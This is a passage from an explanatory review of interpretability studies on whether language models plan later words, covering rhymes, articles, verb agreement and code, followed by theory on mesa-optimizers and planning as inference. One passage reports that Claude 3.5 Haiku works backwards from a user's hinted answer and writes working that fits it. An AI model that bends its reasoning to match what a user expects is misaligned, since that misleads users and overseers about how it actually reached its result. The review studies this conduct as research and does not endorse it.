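The model begins the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line. Other features mark that position as a line ending, which helps attention find it. Attention then brings features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line, where they stay active until the model writes "laid".

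Attribution graphs take the attention weights as given, so Hanna and Ameisen had to test the models' attention to earlier words separately. They identified the near-end features as those that tend to be most active two to four tokens before a line break. When they strengthened these features early in the second line, every model above 0.6B parameters rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some models rhymed several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed the features, these models rhymed less than 20% of the couplets that all of them had rhymed before. Suppressing the line-ending features at the last word of the first line reduced rhyming by about as much.

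They also identified the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line depended most on the near-end features, and redirected that attention elsewhere. Rhyming fell well below its original level but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features. Attention to the end of the first line therefore matters for rhyming, but these five heads don't account for the features' full effect.

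On this account, the rhyme affects the second line only when a few words remain. The model is close to improvising, except that it may represent the rhyme's sound a few tokens before the rhyming word.

### Does the new line suit the new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen then tested both kinds of planning by changing the rhyme. At the last word of the first line, they multiplied the activity of its rhyme features by −3 and added the rhyme features from a randomly chosen couplet with a different sound, at seven times their original activity. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if only the vowel had to match. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, and they consider 40% respectable because the models rhyme only about 60% of the time without the intervention.

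Steering also changed the middle of the line. The researchers counted how many opening tokens each steered line shared with the original, then did the same for unsteered lines sampled with some randomness. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than the randomly sampled ones did. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, they diverged no earlier.

Steering can change a line without making it fit the new rhyme better, so the researchers tested the fit directly. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to suit that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more often from that line. Instead, it reached the rhyme about equally often from both lines.

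The researchers also had the models finish both the original and the steered lines without further steering. From the steered line, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the new wording hardly committed them to the new rhyme. From the original line, they used the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time. That figure was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected couplets that the model rhymed successfully, and a model that always picks the most probable word will tend to repeat the same rhyme.

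Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lack strong backward planning in couplets. That seems right, but the test could easily miss a weaker form. The first line is still in the context, so a model that looks back for the rhyme near the end of the second line can find a suitable word from almost any starting point. Writing the line to fit the rhyme would then make little difference. The steering may also have been too weak. The rule for finding rhyme features finds only some of them, and if steering often fails to produce the new rhyme at the end of the line, it will fail with both versions of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line did have a small advantage, which fits a weak effect that grows with model size.

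### Features that push towards one word

Most of the Qwen3 graphs contain features for a sound in the second line, but a few contain features for a particular word that are active before the model writes it. In one couplet that ends with "in the night", a "say night" feature is active before the phrase is complete. Such features could help a model prepare a short phrase, even if it doesn't plan a whole line.

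To test this away from poetry, Hanna and Ameisen took 100 story openings from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They chose the ten words with the most such features in each model, and set the features to three, five or seven times their original activity while the model continued the story. They counted a continuation as a full success if it met three conditions:

- it contained the word
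- it made sense up to that point
- the words before it had changed to make room for it.

A Claude model judged whether the text made sense, and agreed with the researchers on 80 of 100 sampled examples. The researchers checked the last condition by hand on samples from each model.

The features often made the models write the word. Steering with "night" changed a story about a girl who sees a cat to include "She saw a cat in the night", and steering with "dream" produced a boy who "had a recurring dream". But even in Qwen3-14B, only 10% of continuations met all three conditions, and smaller models did worse. Stronger steering sometimes made the models write the word where it made no sense, or write nothing but that word.

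Most of the good examples are stock phrases, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may work by favouring short sequences that end in the word. That would be backward planning over two or three words. It also seems uncommon in couplets, since only a small minority of the graphs contain such features.

### Why the two conclusions differ

Maar and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of Hanna and Ameisen, and both papers appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Both groups can change a rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line, and both find that planning gets stronger in larger models. They differ mainly over how much the planned rhyme influences the words leading up to it.

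Much of the gap comes from differences between the tests. In the regeneration test, the first line is removed, so any trace of the rhyme in the remaining words can raise the score, and a model passes if it beats chance. In the Qwen3 test, the model can still look up the rhyme in the first line, so the remaining words have to add information beyond that. A model that tends to write "in the" before "night" but otherwise ignores the rhyme could pass the regeneration test and show almost no effect in the Qwen3 test. Both results are compatible with a model looking back for the rhyme late in the line, as Qwen3 does.

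The definitions of success also differ. Maar and colleagues accept any word in a rhyme family as the goal, while Hanna and Ameisen require a context that suits the planned word or concept.

Maar and colleagues also got weaker results when they tried to steer towards a single word. They steered at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", towards either "night" or "light", which both rhyme with "tight". This changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They computed the steering vectors from only a handful of couplets, so better vectors might have a larger effect. They suggest that planning a specific word may emerge only in larger models, which is close to Hanna and Ameisen's view.

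The choice of models explains less. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3, which beat chance on regeneration, as every other family did. But their clearest examples of a rhyme shaping the words before it come from Gemma2 9B, which can hold a rhyme at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen3 because the transcoders they needed weren't available for comparable models in other families. Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B may plan somewhat further ahead, and Maar and colleagues leave open whether using the line break helps these models do so.

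The claim that planning starts at one billion parameters has the weakest support. In small models, the evidence comes from regeneration and from steering at the last word, but such steering would change the rhyme even in a model that chose it late.

Jacopin tried Maar and colleagues' steering method on a small scale. In Llama 3.2 3B, it cut the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30%, while in Gemma 2 2B a slightly weaker version raised it by 20 percentage points. He objects that the same multiplier gives very different steering strengths in different models, because the vector was about 29 times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in Llama 3.2 1B. Some of that gap may only reflect the size of each model's hidden states, and a vector computed as an average difference scales with that size automatically. But when he matched the strength of the intervention, the effect still went in different directions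 in different models. The samples were tiny, and the 30-point drop came from only six changed lines. Jacopin also steered at a fixed layer, four-fifths of the way through each model, whereas Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and found that last-word steering usually works in earlier layers. His results are a reason for caution when comparing models, but they don't show that the original effects aren't real.

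A stricter regeneration test could measure how far ahead each model plans by deleting the last two, three or four words of the line instead of one, again without the first line, and checking whether the rhyme can still be recovered. If Qwen3 relies on looking back near the end of the line, its score should drop to chance once a few words are deleted. In Gemma2 9B, the "-ight" rhyme in "bathed in golden light" should be much harder to recover when the line is cut before "bathed" than when it is cut after "bathed".

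## Do models prepare for later words in ordinary sentences, answers and code?

Couplets are a hard test of planning, because the rhyme may be eight tokens away and many different lines could lead up to it. Choosing between "a" and "an" is a much easier test, because the planned word is only two tokens away and only the article has to fit it. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the noun is "accountant", but with "a" if it is "bookkeeper". To choose the article reliably, a model has to predict how the noun will begin.

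### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen assembled 458 prompts of this kind, each describing a profession or an object. The correct article is "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. The researchers began each prompt with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", so that the models would give the same kind of answer.

Recall for an article is how often a model writes it when the prompt calls for it. Every Qwen3 model had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but a model can achieve that by always writing "a", as the 0.6B and 1.7B models did. Recall for "an" is more informative. It rose through the 4B and 8B models and exceeded 0.8 only at 14B.

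In the 14B model's attribution graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" are already active at "is". They activate features that push the model to write that word, and these activate features that promote "an". To test this on all the prompts, the researchers identified such features automatically. They counted a feature if it was active at the end of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of the ten passages on which it was most active. They set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied their activity by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

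Removing the features for words such as "accountant" made models less likely to write "an", and boosting them made "an" much more likely, with slightly larger gains in larger models. Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often write "a" where "an" is correct. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen features. Removing those occasionally did some harm, but boosting them didn't help.

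Neither change had much effect on prompts that call for "a", perhaps partly because the models made few mistakes there to correct. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the planned word matters more when the model has to override its usual preference, and "a" is the more common article. If so, when a model writes "a therapist", the word "therapist" may have little influence on the choice of "a". A correct article, like a correct rhyme, doesn't by itself show that the model planned ahead.

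### Could the model find the article without planning?

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly. It might do so because its direction in the hidden states happens to resemble the one that makes the model write "an". Combined with a general tendency to write an article after "is", this direct effect would be enough to produce the right article. To isolate it, they repeated both changes while freezing all the other features at their original values. Removing the features then did less damage, and multiplying them by five hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the benefit must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

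They also steered models with these features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the features don't promote articles directly. It also suggests that a planned word affects the words before it only in some contexts.

Another objection is that a model may retrieve "an accountant" as a single unit and write it in two steps, as it might with "New York". Hanna and Ameisen answer this with a verb task. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is 1", while a different answer would call for "are". "Is 1" is hardly a stock phrase, so the model probably isn't retrieving it whole.

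They generated 360 of these prompts. The models nearly always wrote "are" correctly, so "is" is the harder case here, as "an" was before.

| Qwen3 model | Writes "an" where it belongs | Writes "is" where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Rarely, if ever |
| 4B | Sometimes | Slightly less than half the time |
| 8B | More often than 4B | Always |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Always |

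Removing or boosting the features for the upcoming number again had the expected effects, but only where the answer was 1. The results of the freezing test were slightly less clear than for articles because the direct effects were somewhat larger.

The small models can do the subtraction, but they can't use the number before they write it. Every model gave the right number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb. The small models did so even after the wrong verb, writing things like "now there are 1 dog remaining". After an incorrect "is", the 14B and 32B models instead tended to write "1", changing the answer to agree with the verb.

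### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues approached the same problem without features. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and had a Claude model write questions that each noun would answer. For each noun, they used 13 questions to compute a steering vector and kept five for testing. They added the vector at one token near the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

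In all 23 models, steering changed the article in the expected direction. For example, steering a question about elephants towards "whale" made the models write "an" less often and "a" more often. The effect on the nouns was weaker. On questions that strongly suggested one noun, steered models gave the other noun far less often than they did on questions that called for it. Maar and colleagues think the planned answer is spread over several positions and layers, so changing one isn't enough. Steering worked better on questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

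However, the steering vector may contain the article as well as the noun. It is the average difference between the questions for "elephant", which all lead to answers that start with "an", and those for "whale", which lead to answers that start with "a". Steering could therefore change the article without any plan for the noun. A vector computed from the other pairs could test this, because it would carry the difference between "a" and "an" but not the two nouns. If steering with that vector changed the article just as much, the result would be poor evidence of backward planning.

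A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B gives some idea of how serious this problem is. The researchers asked questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and started the model's answer with "Now there". The correct answer was 1 for half the questions and 3 for the rest. Without steering, the model almost always got both the verb and the number right.

When they steered from 3 towards 1, the model wrote "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. On the question about the keys, however, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. There seem to have been only ten test questions for each answer, so if this was one of them, it accounts for almost all of the 9.4%. Steering in the other direction produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. This fits the suspicion that the vector partly encodes the verb, although the model might also have planned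 to write "3" and then corrected the number when it reached that point.

To test whether the verb alone could change the number, Maar and colleagues added "is" to the prompt without steering the model. The model never wrote "1", so for the question about the keys, the vector must have carried information about the number as well as the verb. They call this suggestive evidence of planning, which seems about right. The check works for Gemma3 27B but would be less useful for the larger Qwen3 models, which tend to change the number to suit the verb.

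### Looking for plans in computer programs

Code can show planning over longer distances, because an early bracket or comma often makes sense only because of something later in the line. Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on short Python exercises from the Mostly Basic Programming Problems benchmark, which checks each answer by running it. They used 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow requests) solves.

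Their definition of planning has two criteria. The first, future-token encoding, requires a feature that represents a token the model will write later. To check this, they apply the model's output step to the feature's direction, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and see whether the later token ranks near the top. The second, precursor influence, is their suppression test. Suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one more, and it must make the later token disappear. If a feature meets the first criterion but affects the later token only at the position just before it, they call this improvisation.

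Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives more than 40 million combinations of feature and position, far too many to steer one at a time. Nainani and colleagues first select the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that matter most for the next token and keep those that point to a later token. They steer these in groups that share a position, a layer and a target, then search backwards for the earliest position from which the group has its effect.

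In one exercise, the model has to sort a list of school subjects by their marks. It writes:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second item in each pair, the mark. After `sorted(marks`, the model is about to write the comma, and the "1" is still eight tokens away. The researchers found a feature in the first layer, active on "sorted", whose direction ranks "1" above every other token. When they suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the function ended without a "1". The new program sorts the subjects alphabetically and fails its tests.

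By the two criteria, the model wrote the comma because it planned to write "1", but the steering result doesn't show that the feature represents "1" in particular. Once the model closes the bracket, there is no place left for a "1", so the "1" would disappear whatever the feature represented. A feature that meant only "sort by something in particular" could also pass the steering test. The claim about "1" therefore rests mainly on the first criterion, and Nainani and colleagues found that some features meet both criteria even though only one of the feature's ten top tokens is relevant to the exercise. A stronger test would replace the feature with one for "0" and check whether the model wrote `key=lambda x: x[0]`. In a similar test, replacing "rabbit" with "green" gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a new ending to write towards.

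### Cases that the criteria can't settle

One of two reasons Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" is that the later token may already appear in the prompt. A feature for that token could then reflect attention to the earlier word rather than a plan. In a divisibility exercise, for instance, suppressing features for the word "for" removed an upcoming "for" and changed the code before it. This meets both criteria, but the model had already written "for" on the line above.

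The other reason is that steering may break the model. In an exercise about arranging digits into the largest possible number, suppressing features for a minus sign removed the minus sign, but the model then produced one meaningless line of code followed by rows of quotation marks.

The researchers could label only 24 of the 60 exercises, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Because they couldn't label the other 36, these counts don't show how often the model plans. The model sometimes planned and improvised within the same exercise, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it did each.

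The instruction-tuned model completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria at any point in the line, so Nainani and colleagues classified it as improvisation. They traced "habit" to one group of features for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, active on phrases like "had to grab". Features for "habit" itself had an effect only at the last position, as expected if the model was improvising. The features could have missed a plan, but Jacopin's patching tests on Gemma 2 2B, which didn't depend on features, also found no sign of one.

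### What instruction tuning changes

Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 labelled exercises to the base version of the model, which had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. If failures were unrelated to the labels, the chance of all six falling among the planning exercises would be about 1%. But the planning exercises may simply be harder. The tuned model's perfect score on both groups doesn't rule this out, because the researchers chose exercises that it could solve.

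The individual failures are more informative. One exercise asks for the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid *n* layers high:

*n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) / 6.

Both versions had features for the "2" in this formula before they wrote it. The base model also had features for a minus sign, and it wrote an incorrect formula with one. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. In the exercise about the largest number, the tuned model planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned towards "max" and never sorted them. Suppressing the "sort" features made the tuned model fail in the same way.

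They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of what to plan for but doesn't create the ability to plan. The examples support this, but there are only a few. The features also came from an auxiliary model trained on the base version, so they could have missed something that instruction tuning added.

### Working back from a user's answer

In all these cases, the model has to find the later word itself. Lindsey and colleagues studied a case where the user supplies it. The user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for help with a calculation that involves multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and says they got 4 by hand. Haiku can't easily calculate this cosine. In its written working, it gives the value as 0.8, which produces the user's answer of 4 when multiplied by 5.

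According to the attribution graph, the model reached 0.8 by working backwards. Features for the hinted "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 activate features for dividing by 5, and these lead to features that make the model write "8" after the decimal point. Readers couldn't tell this from the answer alone, because 0.8 is a reasonable estimate of the true value, which is about 0.76 in radians.

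The researchers tested this route by suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the user's hint, the model's working consistently arrived at the new answer. For comparison, they gave it a problem that required the square root of 64, which it can calculate, and it wrote 8 whatever the hint was.

This is a stronger kind of backward planning than choosing "an". A model can learn from many examples that "an" goes with "accountant", but here it has to calculate a suitable intermediate value from the target answer. However, the experiment doesn't show that the model can produce a target itself, since the prompt provides one. Nainani and colleagues' rule about tokens already in the prompt would exclude a case like this.

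Lindsey and colleagues also call the prompt somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't explain why the model used the hint at all.

### Why planning varies between tasks and models

A model that plans on one task may not plan on a similar one. Hanna and Ameisen also tried a Spanish task with almost the same format as the English one. For example, "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) needs "el" before "pulpo" (octopus). No Qwen3 model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the features had little effect because there were few to change. Those few tended to represent the English word, which doesn't determine the Spanish article because "octopus" has no grammatical gender. The researchers suspect that Qwen3 is simply weaker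 in Spanish.

The experiment worked better in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The noun determines which measure word is used. In ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the coming noun with those from another sentence. The models switched to the other noun's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. The effect was about half as large when the other features were frozen, so the direct route matters more here, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

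Further training also affects tasks differently. The base versions of Qwen3 were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training text, since descriptions of people and objects resemble ordinary writing, while instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

The circuits also differ between tasks. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that matter most for planning a rhyme contribute little when the model answers a question. Maar and colleagues found that a head in a later layer seems to matter instead. In the successful Qwen3 cases, features for the planned word activate task-specific features that adjust the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn such circuits one at a time, starting with those that reduce the training loss most. English articles are common, so even a fairly small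 model benefits from getting them right. Couplets are rarer and harder, and a model may run out of capacity before it learns to plan them.

This could explain why the 4B and 8B models get articles right only some of the time. Many features for the planned word are active when these models correctly choose "an", but far fewer are active when they don't. The 0.6B and 1.7B models rarely have any active, and the 14B model has many in both cases. Increasing model size therefore seems to make an existing mechanism more reliable. But size doesn't guarantee planning over longer distances. Even the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models that Ma and Rui tested don't use the line break to hold a rhyme.

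Differences between the two studies help explain how Gemma-2-2B could plan a "1" eight tokens ahead when Qwen3-1.7B can't choose "an". Hanna and Ameisen test whether a model gets the earlier word right across hundreds of prompts, while Nainani and colleagues look for a plan in programs that the model already writes correctly. Code is also more rigid than prose. After `sorted(marks,` convention fixes nearly everything up to the "1", so the model may need to make only one real choice, the comma. In Qwen3, the clearest backward planning also affects a single word just before the planned one, and Hanna and Ameisen report that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14B.

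## How does a standard for choosing differ from a predicted continuation?

If a model represents "rabbit" before writing it, that representation could change the preceding words in two ways. The model may have learned that "like a starving" often comes before animals, so that expecting "rabbit" makes those words more likely. Here "rabbit" is a predicted continuation that influences the text. Or the model may use "rabbit" as an evaluation criterion, comparing several possible next words by how well each leads to it and favouring the one that does best.

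A well-known definition of the second kind of system comes from AI safety research. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

This definition depends on how a system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search for a way to do so was done by the cap's designer, not the cap. Similarly, training searches for weights that give a low loss, but the finished network may only apply rules that this search produced. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that runs its own search. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger defended the focus on internal structure by saying that it is hard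 to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer without knowing what an optimizer looks like.

### Why the scoring role might mark a goal

A chess program that looks ahead represents many future positions, including some in which it loses. Its goal is still to win, because it ranks its moves by how likely they are to lead to a win. Hubinger and colleagues similarly define a mesa-optimizer's objective as whatever criterion it uses to select between possible outputs.

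They also separate a system's objective from its "epistemic model", its information about the world. Suppose a network contains an accurate description of what its training rewards. That description is the network's objective if the network uses it to select outputs, and otherwise it is only part of the epistemic model. Similarly, a planned word could be part of the model's information about the text, like the fact that the poem is about a carrot, or it could be the standard the model uses to select the other words.

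Behaviour is a poor guide to whether a system is applying a standard for choosing or only predicting a continuation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained in an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can. Any system can also be described as if it were maximising something. Even a bottle cap can be said to maximise behaving like a bottle cap, so such a description does not show that a system has a standard for choosing.

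### Two ways to reach the same probability

The same difficulty has an exact form for planned words. Let *x* be the text so far, *a* a possible next token and *z* the word that ends the line. Bayes' rule says that

*p*(*a* | *x*, *z*) = *p*(*a* | *x*) · *p*(*z* | *x*, *a*) / *p*(*z* | *x*).

The left side is how often *a* comes next in lines that go on to end in *z*. A model can learn this directly from text, as an association between end words and the words before them. The right side is the probability of *a* without knowing the ending, multiplied by the probability of reaching *z* after *a*. Dividing by *p*(*z* | *x*) only makes the results add up to 1 across all possible choices of *a*.

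Here is an invented example. Suppose the model has written "His hunger was" and could continue only with "like" or "a".

| | "like" | "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of coming next, whatever the ending | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance of then reaching "rabbit" | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| **Probability if the line ends in "rabbit"** | 77% | 23% |
| Chance of then reaching "habit" | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| **Probability if the line ends in "habit"** | 3% | 97% |

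For "rabbit", the two products are 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and 0.12 is about 77% of their sum. A model that scored both words this way would write "like" 77% of the time, and so would a model that had learned that figure directly. If researchers replaced "rabbit" with "habit", both models would write "like" only 3% of the time. Researchers therefore can't tell from the output which procedure a model uses, even when an intervention changes the output as expected.

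*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests one kind of indirect evidence. A search can find the best option for each new case, whereas ready-made rules have to cover every case in advance. A model that can write towards very unusual end words is therefore more likely to be scoring its options. But a large model learns from so much varied text that its associations may also cover unusual cases quite well.

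Researchers have built systems of both kinds for writing couplets. *FUDGE* (2021) describes a generator that multiplies its next-token probabilities by predictions about the finished text. The predictors learned from 10 million passages written by GPT2-Medium, a small language model. They estimate whether the finished text will be in iambic meter, have the right rhyme sound, and end a sentence at the right place. The program takes the rhyme sound from the first line, starts with ten syllables to go, and updates that number as it writes. This is the right side of Bayes' rule, with a rhyme sound in place of the word *z*. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the language model to take similar information as input and write the line directly, which corresponds to the left side. If both systems had learned their tasks perfectly, they would write the same lines with the same probability,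 but only the first would score its candidates.

A model doesn't even need a goal to settle on an ending early. Suppose it draws an end word from its own forecast, *p*(*z* | *x*), and then writes the words that usually go with it. Averaged over all possible end words, this gives

Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*a* | *x*, *z*) = *p*(*a* | *x*),

which is the ordinary next-token prediction. A pure predictor of text could plan every rhyme in this way without changing how often it writes any word.

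### Planning as inference

Some researchers treat this equivalence as a method of planning. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012) describe *planning as inference*, in which an agent assumes that it will be rewarded and then infers which actions make that assumption most plausible. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) traces the approach to work from 2003.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives it step by step. He adds a variable *O* to each time step, which equals 1 if the step is optimal. The probability of this is exp(*r*), where *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, conditioning on *O* = 1 from now until the end gives

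*p*(*a* | *s*, *O*) ∝ *p*(*O* | *s*, *a*).

This is the same use of Bayes' rule, with success in place of the word "rabbit". To calculate the right side, Levine's algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, finding the chance of success from each state and action. When each action has a certain result, the logarithms of these chances obey

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*′),

where *s*′ is the next state, *Q* is the value of an action and *V* is the value of a state. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of where it leads, as in ordinary planning. If results depend on chance, the method becomes too optimistic, because one very good outcome can outweigh several likely bad ones. Adding a token to a text always has the same immediate result, so that problem doesn't arise here.

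When a system plans by inference, its goal is written as an assumed fact about the future, but the system can still represent that goal separately from its forecasts. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* models how the brain might plan a route. One set of numbers in the model encodes how actions change the situation, and another encodes the destination as a preference over future observations. The model scores candidate routes against that preference, so the destination serves as a standard for choosing even though it is formally a kind of expectation.

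### Do all next-token models look ahead?

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, apply the same mathematics to language models. An energy-based model gives a single score *R* to a complete text, and the text's probability is proportional to exp(*R*). An ordinary language model instead scores one token at a time. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two can represent exactly the same probabilities, provided that the language model's score for adding token *a* to text *s* is

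*q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s* followed by *a*).

Here *r* is the token's immediate contribution to *R*, and *V* is the logarithm of the sum of exp(*q*) over all tokens that could come next. Each *q* includes the value of what follows its token, so *V* covers every possible continuation. If *a* ends the text, there is no *V* to add.

They conclude that next-token models can look ahead in principle. They also trained tiny models of both kinds, with vocabularies and texts small enough for exact calculation, and both reached the same loss. They attribute the planning failures that Bachmann and Nagarajan found to the difficulty of reaching the best solution in training, rather than to the next-token objective itself, which would allow that solution.

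This result shows what a model can represent, but it doesn't show that any model compares continuations. The number of steps needed to calculate *V* directly grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and six tokens still to write, there are 10³⁰ possible continuations. A trained network has to estimate *V* in one pass through its layers. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that this requires *q* both to score the current token and to estimate the value of the future, using only the tokens so far.

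A model's output also doesn't determine the division between *r* and *V*. Adding the same constant to every token's score at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises *V* there and lowers *r* one step earlier. Even a crude model that predicts each word from only the previous one has such a decomposition, so having one doesn't show that a model plans ahead.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) puts the emphasis elsewhere. On its account, next-token models give up the score for the whole text and replace probabilities that would be too expensive to calculate with learned ones. The two views are compatible. A network can reproduce the results of scoring without doing the scoring, even when its training did involve explicit scores. Reinforcement learning, for example, often aims for a model whose probabilities are

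*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*ᵣ(*y* | *x*) · exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)),

where *y* is a whole answer, *p*ᵣ is the model from before this training and *R* is the reward. Blondel and colleagues describe the training as distilling this target distribution into a next-token model. The reward shapes the weights, but the finished model may contain nothing that calculates it.

### The rhyme sound and the end word

A model writing a couplet could apply a standard at two levels. It may use the rhyme sound to find candidates for the last word, such as "rabbit" and "habit". Once it has chosen "rabbit", it may then choose the earlier words in the line by how well they lead to it. A model could do either without the other. It might pick "rabbit" by comparing rhymes and then write the line by association, or it might use the sound to choose each word without ever settling on an ending. Evidence that a model compares rhymes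 therefore doesn't show that it compares ways of leading up to the rhyme it picks.

Some planning research takes a similar approach. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* models how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Its program samples possible subgoals, favouring those useful for the final goal, then searches for actions that reach each one. It keeps or discards a subgoal based partly on how complex the resulting plan is.

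How a system picks its intermediate goal matters, because an attractive goal may be hard to reach. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* raises this problem for systems that draw a goal according to how desirable it is and then infer their actions. In the invented example, "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme equally well. If the model picked one of them at random and then wrote towards it, it would continue with "like" about 40% of the time, halfway between the 77% for "rabbit" and the 3% for "habit". If it required only that the line end in either word, the chances of reaching a rhyme would be 0.42 after "like" and 0.35 after "a". It would then write "like" 34% of the time, less often than before because "habit" is easier to reach.

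These two procedures give different outputs, so researchers could in principle distinguish them from the model's behaviour. But they would need to know the model's probabilities for each route very precisely, and could easily miss a difference of six percentage points.

### Does a standard require search?

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but noted that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

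Demski (2019) objects in *Selection vs Control* that the search-based definition covers only one kind of optimization. That kind is selection, in which a system can try many options, evaluate each and return the best. In control, the system gets only one path and has to steer along it. A thermostat is a simple controller. It usually represents a target temperature, and it turns the heating on or off according to how far the current reading is from the target, but it never compares possible futures. Demski's harder case is a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and steers by fixed formulas. By the search-based definition, the missile has no goal, even though it represents one and acts to achieve it.

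Writing text is a control problem in this sense, because a model can't take back a token once it has written it. Demski points out that the best way we know to build powerful controllers is to put a search inside them, as chess programs do. But a language model could also use "rabbit" more like a thermostat's setting. The stored word would be more than a forecast, because it would steer each next token based on how much of the line was already written. But it would fall short of an evaluation criterion, because the model wouldn't use it to compare candidates.

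A post titled *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that people wouldn't count as mesa-optimizers, since most of their optimizing is implicit. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who probably relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of careful search, without searching in that second. The post suggests that current neural networks may work similarly, using heuristics that contain or approximate parts of a search.

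These objections are good reasons to look for more than search, but comparing options still differs from following an association. Even a partial search would produce evidence, such as scores for two or three candidate words, and researchers can look for it without deciding whether the whole model is an optimizer.

### What to look for inside a model

If a planned word serves as an evaluation criterion, researchers should be able to find the following:

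1. The model represents several candidates at once before it chooses between them.
2. Each candidate has a score that depends on the target.
3. Swapping the target changes the ranking of the same candidates.
4. After researchers force the model to write a wrong word, it heads back towards the same target.

A comparison requires several candidates, but this first condition is easy to satisfy. The last layer always leads to several possible next words, so finding them there is not evidence of a comparison. Hidden states can also hold more than one candidate, as the "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku show. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Thinking into the Future*, argue that having to commit to one token at each step stops models from exploring several continuations, but that commitment applies only to the written text.

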